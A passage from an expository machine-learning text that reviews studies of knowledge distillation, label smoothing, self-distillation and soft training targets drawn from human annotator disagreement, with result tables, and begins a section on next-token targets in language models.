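Hinton and colleagues credited the gains from distillation to the information in the teacher's probabilities. Yuan, Tay and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation via Label Smoothing Regularization*, argued that regularisation from soft targets is at least as important. At T = 1, the two-part loss equals the cross-entropy with a mixed target, which is 1 − λ times the one-hot label plus λ times the teacher's output. If the teacher's output were uniform, this would be label smoothing.

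The idea was tested with teachers that should have had little to offer. One was a network trained for a single epoch. Another was a fixed rule that gave the correct class a probability of 0.99 and divided the remaining 0.01 equally among the others, softened with a temperature of at least 20. The table shows the accuracy of MobileNetV2, a small network, on CIFAR-100 when trained with each teacher.

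| Source of targets | Accuracy of source | Accuracy of MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| One-hot labels only | – | 68.38% |
| Label smoothing | – | 69.32% |
| ResNet-18 after 1 epoch | 15.48% | 70.65% |
| ResNet-50 after 50 epochs | 45.82% | 71.45% |
| Fully trained ResNet-18 | 75.87% | 71.05% |
| Fully trained MobileNetV2 | 68.38% | 70.96% |
| Handmade teacher | 100% | 70.88% |

The handmade teacher, which contains no information about similar classes, produced nearly the same gain as the fully trained ResNet-18. Weaker networks could also teach stronger ones. With MobileNetV2 as its teacher, a ResNet-18 improved from 75.87% to 77.28%.

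Both kinds of evidence are open to some doubt. A network that gets 15% of images right on a task with 100 classes is far better than chance, and may already have learned which broad types of object resemble each other. The handmade teacher did less well when Deng and Zhang tested it with five networks on CIFAR-100. It improved on one-hot labels by 0.05 to 0.97 points, similar to the gains from ordinary label smoothing.

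An earlier speech experiment also found that a simple teacher can help a more complex student. In *Recurrent Neural Network Training with Dark Knowledge Transfer*, Tang, Wang and Zhang (2015) used a feedforward network to teach a recurrent one, which is harder to train on limited data. The recurrent network's word error rate was 13.57% with one-hot labels, 11.32% with soft targets alone at T = 2, and 10.57% with soft targets followed by one-hot training. Tang and colleagues described the soft targets as a form of regularisation or pre-training. Although the teacher was simpler, its word error rate was 11.40%, lower than the student's with one-hot labels.

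Zheng and Yang object that distillation is equivalent to label smoothing only at a temperature of T = 1. At T = 4, distillation made the student's outputs more concentrated than one-hot training did, whereas label smoothing makes them less concentrated. This can happen because the loss compares the softened outputs of both networks, so the student's ordinary outputs can still be extreme. Zheng and Yang therefore removed the temperature from the student's side, which they proved is the same as adding a reward for spread-out outputs to the usual loss. This improved accuracy in their experiments, which suggests that ordinary distillation regularises less than it could, at least at the temperatures developers normally use.

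### Separating the teacher's contributions

Tang, Shivanna and colleagues tried to measure each effect by building targets that contained only part of the teacher's output. One target kept the teacher's probability for the correct class on each image and shared the rest equally among the wrong classes. Another was the same for every image of a class and gave larger shares to wrong classes whose last-layer weights in the teacher pointed in a similar direction to those of the correct class. The table shows their results for a ResNet-20 student on CIFAR-100 and a ResNet-50 student on ImageNet, averaged over four runs.

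| Targets | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| One-hot labels | 72.51% | 76.34% |
| Label smoothing | 73.87% | 76.83% |
| Class similarity only | 74.30% | 76.95% |
| Teacher's confidence in the correct class only | 75.08% | 77.00% |
| Both of these | 75.24% | 77.17% |
| Full distillation | 75.94% | 77.49% |

Label smoothing achieved about 40% of the gain from full distillation on both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, the teacher's confidence in each image's correct class added more than the similarity between classes did. On ImageNet, the two contributions were too close to tell which was larger.

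The teacher's confidence changes how much each image affects the student. Suppose the student gives "cat" a probability of 0.6 on two images, and the teacher gives it 0.95 on the first and 0.70 on the second. With T = 1 and λ = 0.5, the gradient on the cat logit is −0.375 for the first and −0.25 for the second, compared with −0.4 for both under one-hot labels. The second, more ambiguous image therefore has less influence. The teacher's confidence provides information about individual images that one-hot labels and label smoothing don't, but it doesn't show which classes are alike.

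How much the class similarity in a teacher's targets helps depends on the data. Tang, Shivanna and colleagues generated artificial datasets with 50 classes in ten groups and varied how much the classes in each group resembled each other. When the classes in a group did not resemble each other, targets with only the teacher's confidence gave 57.05% accuracy and targets with only class similarity gave 51.90%. At the strongest resemblance in the comparison, confidence alone gave 56.25% and class similarity alone gave 57.20%.

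A student can be more accurate when it learns from only the teacher's largest probabilities. On CIFAR-100, keeping the largest 25 of the 100 probabilities and spreading the remaining probability equally over the other classes raised accuracy from 75.94% to 76.17%. On ImageNet, keeping the largest 500 of 1,000 raised it from 77.49% to 77.85%. These results suggest that the probabilities of unrelated classes are mostly noise, which a high temperature makes more prominent.

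### Bias and variance by image

Zhou and colleagues (2021) also argue that the balance between the bias soft targets add and the variance they remove differs from image to image and changes during training.

At temperature T = 1, the one-hot label contributes p − 1 to the gradient on the correct logit, where p is the student's probability for the correct class. Replacing the label with the soft target adds 1 − t, where t is the teacher's probability for that class. The second contribution outweighs the first when p > t, meaning the student is more confident than the teacher. If p = 0.9 and t = 0.8, the contributions are −0.1 and 0.2, so the soft target lowers the student's confidence. Zhou and colleagues call such images "regularization samples". The formula is more complicated at higher temperatures, but they still compare the two contributions.

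One experiment tested what certain images contribute by distilling a wide ResNet into a smaller one on CIFAR-100 at temperature T = 4. All the images kept their one-hot loss, but only some also had the soft-target loss.

| Images with the soft-target loss | Student accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 73.26% |
| Regularisation samples only | 73.86% |
| All other images | 74.59% |
| All images | 74.92% |
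| All images, weighted | 75.78% |

Both groups of images contributed to the gain, but most of it came from those on which the soft target did not dominate the one-hot label. The proposed method, shown in the last row, multiplies each image's soft-target loss by 1 − exp(−s/t′), where s and t′ are the student's and the teacher's cross-entropy with the label. The factor is 0.39 when the student's loss is half the teacher's and 0.86 when it is double, so the soft targets count for less on images the student already fits well. On ImageNet, this weighting raised the accuracy of a ResNet-18 student from 70.67% to 72.04%.

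Another experiment removed the correct class's term from the soft-target loss, to transfer only the resemblances between classes. Accuracy was 73.51%, barely above one-hot training. This may understate the value of similarity, because the altered loss still pushes up the logits of the wrong classes even when the student matches the teacher exactly.

### Students that do not match their teachers

If distillation works by transferring the teacher's knowledge, students that match their teachers more closely should do better. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* by measuring how often the teacher and student chose the same class on test images.

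In an easy case, the teacher was a small LeNet trained on 200 MNIST digits, and the student had the same architecture but was trained on the teacher's outputs for the full MNIST training set and extra handwritten characters. With enough examples, the student agreed with the teacher on more than 99% of test images and was no more accurate than the teacher.

On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-56 student did not come close to this level of agreement with its ResNet-56 teacher, although a student of the same design could in principle have matched the teacher exactly. When Stanton and colleagues added artificial images to the distillation data, agreement increased but the student's accuracy fell. The student had been more accurate than its teacher, which a perfect copy could not be. When a network teaches an identical one, any gain in accuracy must therefore come from the ways in which the student differs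 from the teacher, which favours the regularisation account.

When the teacher was instead an average of three ResNet-56 networks, which was more accurate than any one of them, extra images increased the student's agreement with the teacher and slightly increased its accuracy. A large gap between student and teacher remained, and the student that matched best was not always the most accurate. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) also found only a weak link between agreement and performance in language models.

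Stanton and colleagues found that increasing the student's size had very little effect on its agreement with the averaged teacher. They identified difficulties in optimisation as a key reason for the disagreement, since students failed to match their teachers even on the images used for distillation.

### Training with less data

Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* that distillation and label smoothing respond differently when the amount of data changes, contrary to the smoothing account's prediction. They trained a teacher on a full dataset and students on part of it. The table shows the students' accuracy on CIFAR-100 with one-hot labels and the gain in percentage points from each alternative.

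| Share of data for the student | One-hot labels | Gain from smoothing | Gain from distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12.44% | 0.48 | 9.77 |
| 10% | 35.36% | 0.38 | 25.46 |
| 20% | 53.21% | 0.48 | 16.72 |
| 40% | 65.66% | 0.60 | 8.75 |
| 100% | 74.42% | 0.47 | 2.12 |

Smoothing gained about half a point regardless of the amount of data, while distillation gained up to 25 points. Lanzillotta and colleagues conclude that their results disprove the smoothing account and support the view that the teacher's probabilities contain useful information.

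As in Hinton and colleagues' speech experiment, most of these teachers had trained on images that their students had not. The large gains in the first four rows therefore show how well soft targets transfer what a teacher learned from other data. The last row is a fairer test of the dispute because both networks trained on the same images. Distillation's gain there is much smaller, but still more than four times that of smoothing. On CIFAR-10 with all the data, distillation gained 1.53 points and smoothing gained 0.28.

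Distillation from a teacher trained on other data does not always help the student. One study used networks pretrained on a large version of ImageNet as teachers, after retraining only the last layer for each of six new tasks. On 1,020 photographs of flowers, distillation raised the student's accuracy from 35.84% to 41.37%. On 75,750 photographs of food, it lowered the student's accuracy from 81.84% to 75.09%. The food teacher was only 70.76% accurate, well below what the student achieved with labels alone. But a weak teacher did not always do harm, since a teacher with 55.03% accuracy on car models raised its student's accuracy from 70.20% to 73.84%.

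The evidence indicates that a generic soft target provides part of the benefit, and sometimes most of it, when teacher and student train on the same data. It cannot explain why the student recognised 3s without training on any, or why the gains are large when the student has little data.

### Teachers as estimates of the true probabilities

The variance argument for soft targets suggests a different way to judge a teacher, by how close its outputs are to p(y|x). *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers*, by Morad, Shlezinger and Eldar (January 2026), works out what this means for gradient descent on small random batches.

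With one-hot labels, even a network that outputs the true probabilities for the blurry photograph still gets a push towards whichever class its label names. With the true probabilities as targets, the gradient is zero on every example, so training can settle. For a step size η, Morad and colleagues prove that the expected squared distance to the best weights after n steps is at most

(1 − ημ)ⁿ × (squared distance at the start),

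where μ describes how steeply the loss rises away from its minimum. If ημ = 0.01, the limit falls to 0.7% of its starting value after 500 steps. The standard result for one-hot labels has an additional term, proportional to η times the noise in the gradient, which does not shrink as training continues. The proof assumes that the student can represent the true probabilities exactly and that its loss has a simple shape, neither of which holds in general for deep networks.

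Real teachers make errors, which bring back the additional term in proportion to their size. In this analysis, a teacher helps if its errors add less noise than drawing a one-hot label does. For the blurry photograph, the label adds a variance of 0.445 to the gradient on the logits, while a teacher whose probabilities are typically off by 0.1 for each of the three classes adds about 0.03. For a sharp photograph of a cat, the label has no variance, so any noise from the teacher makes training worse. The analysis assumes that the teacher's errors average out to zero, which is not true of a consistently overconfident teacher.

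Morad and colleagues compared ordinary teachers with Bayesian ones, which average the predictions of many random versions of their weights and tend to be better calibrated. Across 12 pairs of teacher and student on CIFAR-100, students were 0.81 to 4.27 points more accurate with a Bayesian teacher than with an ordinary one. The largest gain came with a ResNet-50 teaching a small wide ResNet. The student reached 73.63% with the Bayesian teacher and 69.36% with the ordinary one, although the Bayesian teacher was only 0.26 points more accurate than the ordinary teacher. A second type of Bayesian teacher, made from an already trained network, was 0.58 points less accurate than the ordinary teacher, yet its student reached 72.52%.

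A teacher's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well it teaches. The experiment is weaker evidence that some teachers teach better because their outputs are closer to p(y|x), since nobody knows the true probabilities for these images. Averaging many predictions also softens a teacher's outputs, which could help in other ways.

### Learning with retrospection

Distillation normally requires a second network, but a network can also learn from its own outputs. In the simplest form of self-distillation, a developer trains a network, then trains a new copy on the first network's outputs. Yuan and colleagues found that this raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 75.87% to 77.10%, about the same gain as with a ResNet-50 teacher. *Two mathematical models of knowledge distillation* (2026) cites an analysis in which repeated self-distillation progressively shrinks a simple model's coefficients,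 and so acts as a strong regulariser.

Deng and Zhang's method, learning with retrospection, needs only one training run. For the first k epochs, the network trains on one-hot labels as usual. It then stores its softened output for every training image and uses these as additional targets for the next k epochs, after which it replaces them with newer outputs. The loss is

L = (1 − w) × (cross-entropy with the one-hot label) + wT² × (divergence from the stored output at temperature T),

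where the divergence is the cross-entropy with the stored output minus a constant. The weight w is 0.9 times the share of training completed at the last update. With k = 5 and 200 epochs in total, it is 0.45 halfway through and reaches about 0.88 at the end. Early outputs are often wrong, so they count for little, and the one-hot labels matter less as the outputs improve.

Learning with retrospection takes much less computation than distillation, which involves training a teacher and then running it on every image. It reuses outputs the network has already computed and only has to store them. For CIFAR-100, that is 100 numbers for each of 50,000 images.

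The table shows test accuracy on CIFAR-100, averaged over three runs.

| Network | One-hot labels | Label smoothing | Learning with retrospection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56 | 72.00% | 72.05% | 74.25% |
| WideResNet | 76.43% | 76.45% | 77.88% |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 71.12% | 71.90% | 73.53% |
| VGG-16 | 74.16% | 74.75% | 75.24% |
| PreAct ResNet-18 | 77.31% | 78.24% | 79.73% |

The method beat one-hot labels by 1.1 to 2.4 points and label smoothing by 0.5 to 2.2. The WideResNet and VGG-16 figures are somewhat inflated because they match the best test results over several values of k. With k = 5 and T = 5 for every network, the gains over one-hot labels were 0.9 to 2.4 points. Updating the targets only once, at epoch 100, removed most of the benefit and left the PreAct ResNet-18 a point below one-hot training.

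Retrospection also improved calibration. The ShuffleNetV2's ECE fell from 12.60% with one-hot labels to 3.16% with smoothing and 2.87% with retrospection. For the PreAct ResNet-18, smoothing raised the ECE from 7.52% to 10.81%, while retrospection lowered it to 3.53%.

Deng and Zhang attribute the gains from retrospection to both the softer targets and the information about which classes each image resembles. As evidence for the second, they point to larger gains on datasets of similar classes. On photographs of bird species, for example, a ResNet-18 reached 61.09% accuracy with one-hot labels, 63.57% with label smoothing and 66.47% with retrospection. They did not test the two effects separately, for instance by keeping the stored probability of the correct class and sharing the rest equally among the other classes.

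Since the stored outputs come from the network itself, they cannot add information it never had, but they can preserve information that further one-hot training would remove. This is clearest when some labels are wrong, since one-hot training eventually memorises them. With 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels replaced by random ones, a network trained on one-hot labels peaked at 88.89% test accuracy and ended at 66.32%. Retrospection barely raised the peak, to 89.43%, but it prevented almost all of the later decline, and the network ended at 89.14%.

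## Soft targets taken from human disagreement

A teacher network's outputs are one estimate of p(y|x). Another is the share of votes each class receives when many people label the same image, and these shares can be used as the target. Developers often have such votes already, because they collect several labels per example before reducing them to the majority label.

### CIFAR-10H

Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, showed the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 to 2,571 paid workers, who each sorted 200 images into the ten classes. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10H, contains 511,400 judgements, about 51 per image. CIFAR-10 was suitable because its photographs are only 32 pixels wide, so people disagree about some of them. On sharp photographs of clearly different objects, people make so few errors that 50 judgements per image would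 show little disagreement.

They trained eight types of convolutional network from scratch on 9,000 of these images at a time, using either the vote shares or the original one-hot labels as targets. They tested the networks on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, which the networks had not seen, and on several sets that differed more from the training data. The most distant set consisted of shrunken ImageNet photographs of things related to the CIFAR-10 classes, with a zebra counted as a horse and a gazelle as a deer. The table shows averages over the eight networks, with NLL measured against the original labels.

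| Test set | Accuracy, one-hot | Accuracy, vote shares | NLL, one-hot | NLL, vote shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 83.5% | 84.5% | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Most distant set | 49.4% | 51.4% | 2.9 | 1.8 |

Training on vote shares gave higher accuracy and lower NLL for every network on every test set. The gains in accuracy were small, but NLL fell by 29% on CIFAR-10 and 38% on the most distant set. Most of that reduction came from the networks' mistakes, because networks trained on vote shares were much less confident when they were wrong and only slightly less confident when they were right. Peterson and colleagues did not compare vote shares with temperature scaling, which might have achieved part of the reduction without extra labels.

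### Votes for each image and averages for each class

The votes show which classes people often confuse, and also which images confuse them. To separate the two, Peterson and colleagues averaged the vote shares within each class, so that every cat image had the same soft target. They first trained the networks on the 50,000 ordinary training images with one-hot labels, then fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10H images with different kinds of target. The table gives the soft NLL for three of the networks, which is the cross-entropy against the vote shares of images the networks had not seen.

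| Targets in fine-tuning | VGG | PreAct ResNet | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| One-hot labels | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Mixup | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Average votes for the class | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Vote shares for the image | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| One vote, drawn again each epoch | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.31 |

Training on class averages achieved 60% to 74% of the improvement over one-hot labels that training on each image's vote shares gave. Mixup, which uses no human votes, beat the class averages on two of the three networks, so much of the improvement may come from softer targets of any kind. The rest seems to require votes on individual images. Averaging the outputs of all eight networks before fine-tuning gave a soft NLL of 0.41, also worse than training on each image's votes.

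The result depends on the labels used for testing. When tested against the original one-hot labels of the held-out images, all three networks did slightly worse after fine-tuning on vote shares than on one-hot labels. The DenseNet's NLL was 0.17 with vote shares and 0.14 with one-hot labels. On CIFAR-10.1, a set of newly collected photographs of the same ten classes, all three networks did better with vote shares, and the DenseNet's NLL was 0.40, compared with 0.51 with one-hot labels.

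Peterson and colleagues also tested whether the fine-tuned networks resisted adversarial attacks, which make small changes to an image to raise the network's loss. Under a simple one-step attack, fine-tuning on vote shares instead of one-hot labels improved the accuracy of five of the eight networks, in one case from 24% to 35%. Under a stronger attack with many steps, accuracy fell to 0% with one-hot labels and 1% with vote shares.

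### The same votes as one-hot targets

The networks in the last row of the table trained on one-hot labels. At each epoch, every image's label was drawn at random from its votes, and the results were as good as when training on the vote shares. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh studied this comparison more closely. They trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on 8,000 CIFAR-10H images, tested it on the other 2,000, and repeated this ten times for each kind of target.

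| Targets | Soft NLL | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.728 | 85.7% | 7.0% |
| Label smoothing | 0.626 | 85.9% | 6.0% |
| Mixup | 0.553 | 88.2% | 9.8% |
| Vote shares | 0.510 | 86.9% | 1.9% |
| One vote, drawn again each epoch | 0.505 | 87.0% | 1.9% |

Drawn votes and vote shares have the same average loss, so it is unsurprising that they led to nearly the same result. The majority label did much worse. If seven of ten people call a photograph a cat and three call it a dog, a network trained for 200 epochs gets the label "dog" about 60 times with drawn votes and never with the majority label. Drawn votes and majority labels are both one-hot, so the difference in results must come from the votes that the majority label discards.

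One-hot labels can therefore convey human disagreement, but only if they are redrawn during training. The soft NLL rose when Gheibi and Ghazizadeh redrew the labels less often. In practice, the problem is that ordinary datasets record a single fixed label for each example.

They also tested whether the votes must belong to the right image by giving each image the votes of another image chosen at random. Accuracy fell to 12% and the soft NLL rose to 2.297. A network that gives all ten classes equal probability has a soft NLL of log 10, or 2.303, so this one had learned almost nothing. Because a photograph of a cat could now have the votes for a truck, exchanging votes only between images of the same class would have been a better test of whether the details of each image's votes matter. The closest comparison is with the class averages in the previous experiment, which did worse than each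 image's own votes.

Drawn votes may even be better than vote shares when there are few annotators. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh simulated 5, 10, 25 and 50 annotators per image and compared vote shares with three ways of presenting the votes one at a time as one-hot targets. The one-hot targets had the lower soft NLL in all 12 comparisons. With five annotators, it was 0.560 for drawn votes and 0.586 for vote shares. But each comparison used only five runs, and no difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Vote shares also did worse with 50 annotators (0.563) than with 25 (0.539), which suggests that random variation between runs was about as large as the effect.

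### Which items people dispute

Label smoothing also produces soft targets, and it needs no extra annotation. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, tested whether it could replace human votes on natural language inference. In this task, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. People often disagree about the answer, for instance about whether "a man is asleep on a train" implies that the man is travelling. The dataset, ChaosNLI, has 3,113 sentence pairs with 100 judgements each.

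Kohli fine-tuned DeBERTa, a language model with 86 million parameters, on 2,179 of the pairs and tested it on 467 others. One measure was the KL divergence, the amount by which the cross-entropy against the vote shares exceeds its lowest possible value. Another was the correlation, across pairs, between the entropy of the model's output and the entropy of the human votes. Entropy, −Σ p(k) log p(k), is 0 when one class has all the probability and highest when the classes are equally probable. A high correlation means that the model is uncertain about the same pairs that people dispute.

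| Targets | Accuracy | KL divergence | Entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 76.9% | 0.226 | 0.487 |
| Smoothing, α = 0.05 | 76.5% | 0.199 | 0.489 |
| Smoothing, α = 0.2 | 76.4% | 0.175 | 0.483 |
| Smoothing, α = 0.5 | 77.5% | 0.201 | 0.446 |
| Vote shares | 77.8% | 0.136 | 0.643 |

The difference in accuracy between vote shares and majority labels could be due to chance. Smoothing brought the model's probabilities closer to the votes, but none of the five strengths tested improved the entropy correlation by more than 0.002, because smoothing treats every item alike. With three classes and α = 0.3, the target is 0.8 for the majority class and 0.1 for each of the others, whether 99 people agreed or only 40 did. Such targets lower the model's confidence on every item without any information about which items should have lower confidence.

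Splitting the test items into thirds by how much people disagreed shows the cost of this. The figures are KL divergences.

| Targets | Least disputed | Middle | Most disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.158 | 0.222 | 0.299 |
| Smoothing, α = 0.3 | 0.177 | 0.177 | 0.177 |
| Smoothing, α = 0.5 | 0.265 | 0.196 | 0.143 |
| Vote shares | 0.121 | 0.121 | 0.167 |

Heavy smoothing did slightly better than the vote-based targets on the most disputed items, where people's answers were nearly evenly spread, but its divergence on the clearest items was more than twice as high. Temperature scaling has the same limitation because it applies one temperature to every item. After temperature scaling, the best smoothed model reached an entropy correlation of only 0.494.

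A model trained on vote shares has an advantage when the test also uses vote shares. Kohli therefore trained models on the votes of 80 annotators and tested them on the votes of the other 20. The correlation was 0.577 with vote shares and at most 0.417 with smoothing. The gap was larger for a second language model, RoBERTa, where the correlation was 0.615 with vote shares and at most 0.366 with smoothing.

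### Why calibration error can favour majority labels

The model trained on majority labels looked best on the usual measure of calibration, expected calibration error (ECE), with 3.6% compared with 9.8% for the model trained on vote shares. Kohli calculated ECE by counting an answer as correct if it matched the majority label.

Suppose that for each of 100 sentence pairs, 62% of people say "implies", 25% say "neither" and 13% say "contradicts". A model that outputs exactly these probabilities has a confidence of 0.62. Its accuracy against the majority labels is 100%, so its ECE is 38%. A model that gives "implies" a probability of 0.99 and splits the rest evenly has an ECE of 1%, but its average loss on the answer of a randomly chosen person is 2.02, compared with 0.91 for the first model. Majority labels therefore distort the measurement of calibration here, just as they distorted the fitted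 temperature in the problem described earlier.

Kohli also used a version of the ECE that compares the probability of each class with its average vote share. By this measure, the model trained on vote shares had an error of 3.1% and the one trained on majority labels had an error of 9.0%, so the ranking reversed.

In Gheibi and Ghazizadeh's experiment, by contrast, training on vote shares gave a much lower ECE than training on majority labels, even by the ordinary measure. The difference probably comes from the data and the training. Peterson and colleagues found that about 30% of the CIFAR-10H images account for most of the disagreement, so the votes nearly match the majority label for most images. The ResNet was also trained from scratch for 200 epochs on few images, which makes a model trained on one-hot targets very overconfident, while DeBERTa was trained for only five epochs after extensive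 pretraining. Ordinary ECE can therefore still reveal overconfidence on datasets with little disagreement, but it becomes misleading as disagreement grows.

### How many annotators are enough

Kohli trained models on random subsets of the 100 judgements for each pair to find out how many judgements a soft target needs. Using all 100 instead of majority labels improved the models, and the table shows how much of that improvement they achieved with each number of annotators.

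| Annotators per item | Improvement in KL divergence | Improvement in entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 5 | 85% | 62% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |

About ten annotators are enough to get most of the improvement in KL divergence, while the entropy correlation needs 20 to 50. KL divergence depends mainly on the probability of the most popular answer, which you can estimate fairly well from a few votes. Entropy also depends on the less popular answers. In the example above, 13% of people say "contradicts". The chance that nobody says so is 66% with three annotators, 25% with ten and 6% with 20. Three votes can split only 3–0, 2–1 or 1–1–1, so the targets can distinguish only three levels of disagreement.

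Even with three annotators per item, training on their votes worked better than smoothing. It gave a KL divergence of 0.154 and an entropy correlation of 0.569, while the best results with smoothing were 0.175 and 0.489. Three votes are a poor measure of how much people disagree about an item, but the model trains on votes for many similar items and can presumably average out some of the noise.

Adding a third of a vote to each class improves soft targets built from few votes. It turns a 7–3–0 split from (0.70, 0.30, 0) into (0.67, 0.30, 0.03), so no answer has a target of exactly 0. With ten annotators, this lowered the KL divergence to 0.137, against 0.136 with all 100. The entropy correlation was still lower, at 0.617 with ten annotators against 0.640 with 100.

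The pattern was similar on 990 conversations, each rated safe or unsafe by at least 58 people. Labels from three annotators gave 90% of the improvement in KL divergence and 62% of the improvement in entropy correlation. These annotator counts may be slightly too low for practical use, at least on ChaosNLI, because Kohli always used all 100 votes on the validation items to choose which version of each model to keep.

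### Corrected labels and softer labels

Collecting new votes can also correct mistakes in the original labels. If an image is labeled "dog" but most people call it a cat, replacing the label with the vote shares both softens the target and changes its most probable class. Peterson and colleagues compared vote shares with the original CIFAR-10 labels, so their gains might partly come from such corrections. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh and Kohli avoided this problem by taking their majority labels from the same votes as their soft targets.

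Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, measured the two effects separately. They collected new labels for about 5,500 images of digits, selected to include many difficult ones. Some images came from MNIST. The rest came from a synthetic dataset made by blending two digits per image, with original targets produced by a classifier. Annotators answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each of the ten digits, and each image had six annotators on average. The new majority label differed from the original for about 3% of the MNIST images and 33% of the synthetic ones.

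They then trained three small networks on the original targets, the new majority labels and the new soft targets. Comparing results for the first two kinds of target shows the effect of correcting labels, and comparing the last two shows the effect of softening them. The table gives results for LeNet, the most accurate of the three networks. An image is "disputed" if its annotators did not all agree, and accuracy is the share of images on which the network chose the new majority label.

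| Test images | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, new majority | Accuracy, soft | KL, original | KL, new majority | KL, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, unanimous | 93.9% | 93.5% | 95.2% | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| MNIST, disputed | 73.9% | 73.7% | 76.6% | 2.21 | 1.66 | 0.67 |
| Synthetic, unanimous | 77.7% | 92.5% | 96.5% | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Synthetic, disputed | 56.3% | 60.7% | 65.1% | 1.61 | 0.91 | 0.48 |

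On MNIST, correcting the labels did not improve accuracy, so the gain of about three points on disputed images came from the soft targets. On the unanimous synthetic images, correcting the labels accounted for 14.8 of the 18.8 points gained. Comparing only the original and soft targets would have made that whole gain look like an effect of softness.

The soft targets helped most clearly on disputed images, where they cut KL divergence by about half or more compared with the new majority labels. They barely changed KL divergence on unanimous images, as expected, since a unanimous vote is itself a one-hot label. Accuracy on unanimous images still rose slightly, so the networks must have learned something useful from the softer targets on other images. Many of the accuracy gains were small compared with the variation between runs, especially on MNIST.

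The synthetic digits also show that a model's soft targets can be a poor substitute for human ones. Pavlovic and colleagues measured the correlation between a network's confidence in each image and the share of annotators who were unsure about it. For a network with two hidden layers, the correlation was −0.72 with human soft targets, −0.38 with majority labels and −0.10 with the classifier's soft targets. The classifier's targets were soft on different images from the ones people found hard. This result comes from one dataset and one way of generating labels, and a better teacher model might match human uncertainty more closely.

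### What votes measure

People can disagree about an image that has a definite correct label. If someone writes a 7 that most people read as a 1, the writer's intention still makes 7 the correct label. Similarly, a tiny blurred photograph may be of a cat even if a third of viewers see a dog. In such cases the votes measure how hard the image is for people. They are useful training targets to the extent that people's doubts resemble the real chance of error, and the accuracy gains on CIFAR-10 suggest that they partly do.

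Other tasks, such as judging whether an email is polite, have no correct answer beyond human opinion. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, argue that when people disagree for good reasons, their vote shares are the correct target, not a noisy estimate of it. They compared training on vote shares with training on majority labels, using CIFAR-10H, ChaosNLI and a dataset that includes politeness ratings. Training on vote shares gave equal or better accuracy on all three datasets and lowered the KL divergence from the human votes by 32% on average.

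Methods that assume a single true answer can destroy this information. The Dawid–Skene model, a standard method for combining labels from many annotators, estimates how reliable each annotator is and infers the true label. When Kohli applied it to the safety ratings, it gave one class a probability above 0.99 for 92% of the conversations because it treated legitimate disagreement as annotator error. Such a method suits tasks where annotators make mistakes about a definite fact, but raw vote counts are the better target for disputed judgements.

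### Cost and scale

Peterson and colleagues paid each worker $1.50 for about 15 minutes of labeling, or roughly $3,900 in total for 10,000 images. At the same rate per image, labeling the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 would cost about $19,000, and the 1.3 million images of ImageNet about $500,000. The ImageNet estimate is surely too low, because sorting an image into one of a thousand classes takes much longer than choosing among ten.

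Collecting fewer votes would reduce the cost. Pavlovic and colleagues conclude that six careful annotations per image are enough for large gains in calibration, but they did not test other numbers, so more annotations might help further. Another option is to ask each person for more information. In *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022) asked annotators for the probabilities of several classes, so that each person provided a soft target. Pavlovic and colleagues object that people are bad at stating numerical probabilities, so they let annotators answer "unsure" instead.

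A developer could also collect extra votes only for the images that people dispute, but a small initial round of votes can miss some of those images. If 10% of people would call a photograph a dog and the rest a cat, three annotators will all say "cat" 73% of the time.

Collecting more votes per image leaves less of a labeling budget for new images. In Peterson and colleagues' first experiment, networks trained on 9,000 images with about 51 votes each had an average NLL of 0.5 against the original labels. Seven of the networks trained on 50,000 images with one label each had NLLs between 0.10 and 0.26. The experiments used different test images and training settings, but the gap is large, and the second set of networks needed about a ninth as many labels. For ordinary classification, new images therefore seem to be a better use of the budget. The one-hot networks still matched the human votes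 poorly until they were fine-tuned on them, so votes are more useful to a developer who needs to know where people would disagree. Kohli leaves open how best to divide a fixed budget between items and annotators.

All of this evidence comes from small training sets of at most 9,000 images or 2,179 sentence pairs. If Menon and colleagues' analysis holds for larger sets, a network trained on one randomly chosen vote per item might eventually learn as much as one trained on many votes, provided it does not memorise the single votes, while a network trained on majority labels would still be overconfident about disputed items. None of these studies tested either prediction on a large dataset.

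## One-hot targets in language models

A language model is a classifier whose classes are tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. During pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the target at each position is a one-hot label for the token that came next in the text, so a document of 1,000 tokens supplies about 1,000 labelled examples. One-hot labels should do less harm here than in image classification because they come from the text itself.

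### The next token as a draw

Several words could follow most pieces of text, and the author of each document chose one. The next token is therefore a sample from the distribution of possible continuations, and may not be the most common one.

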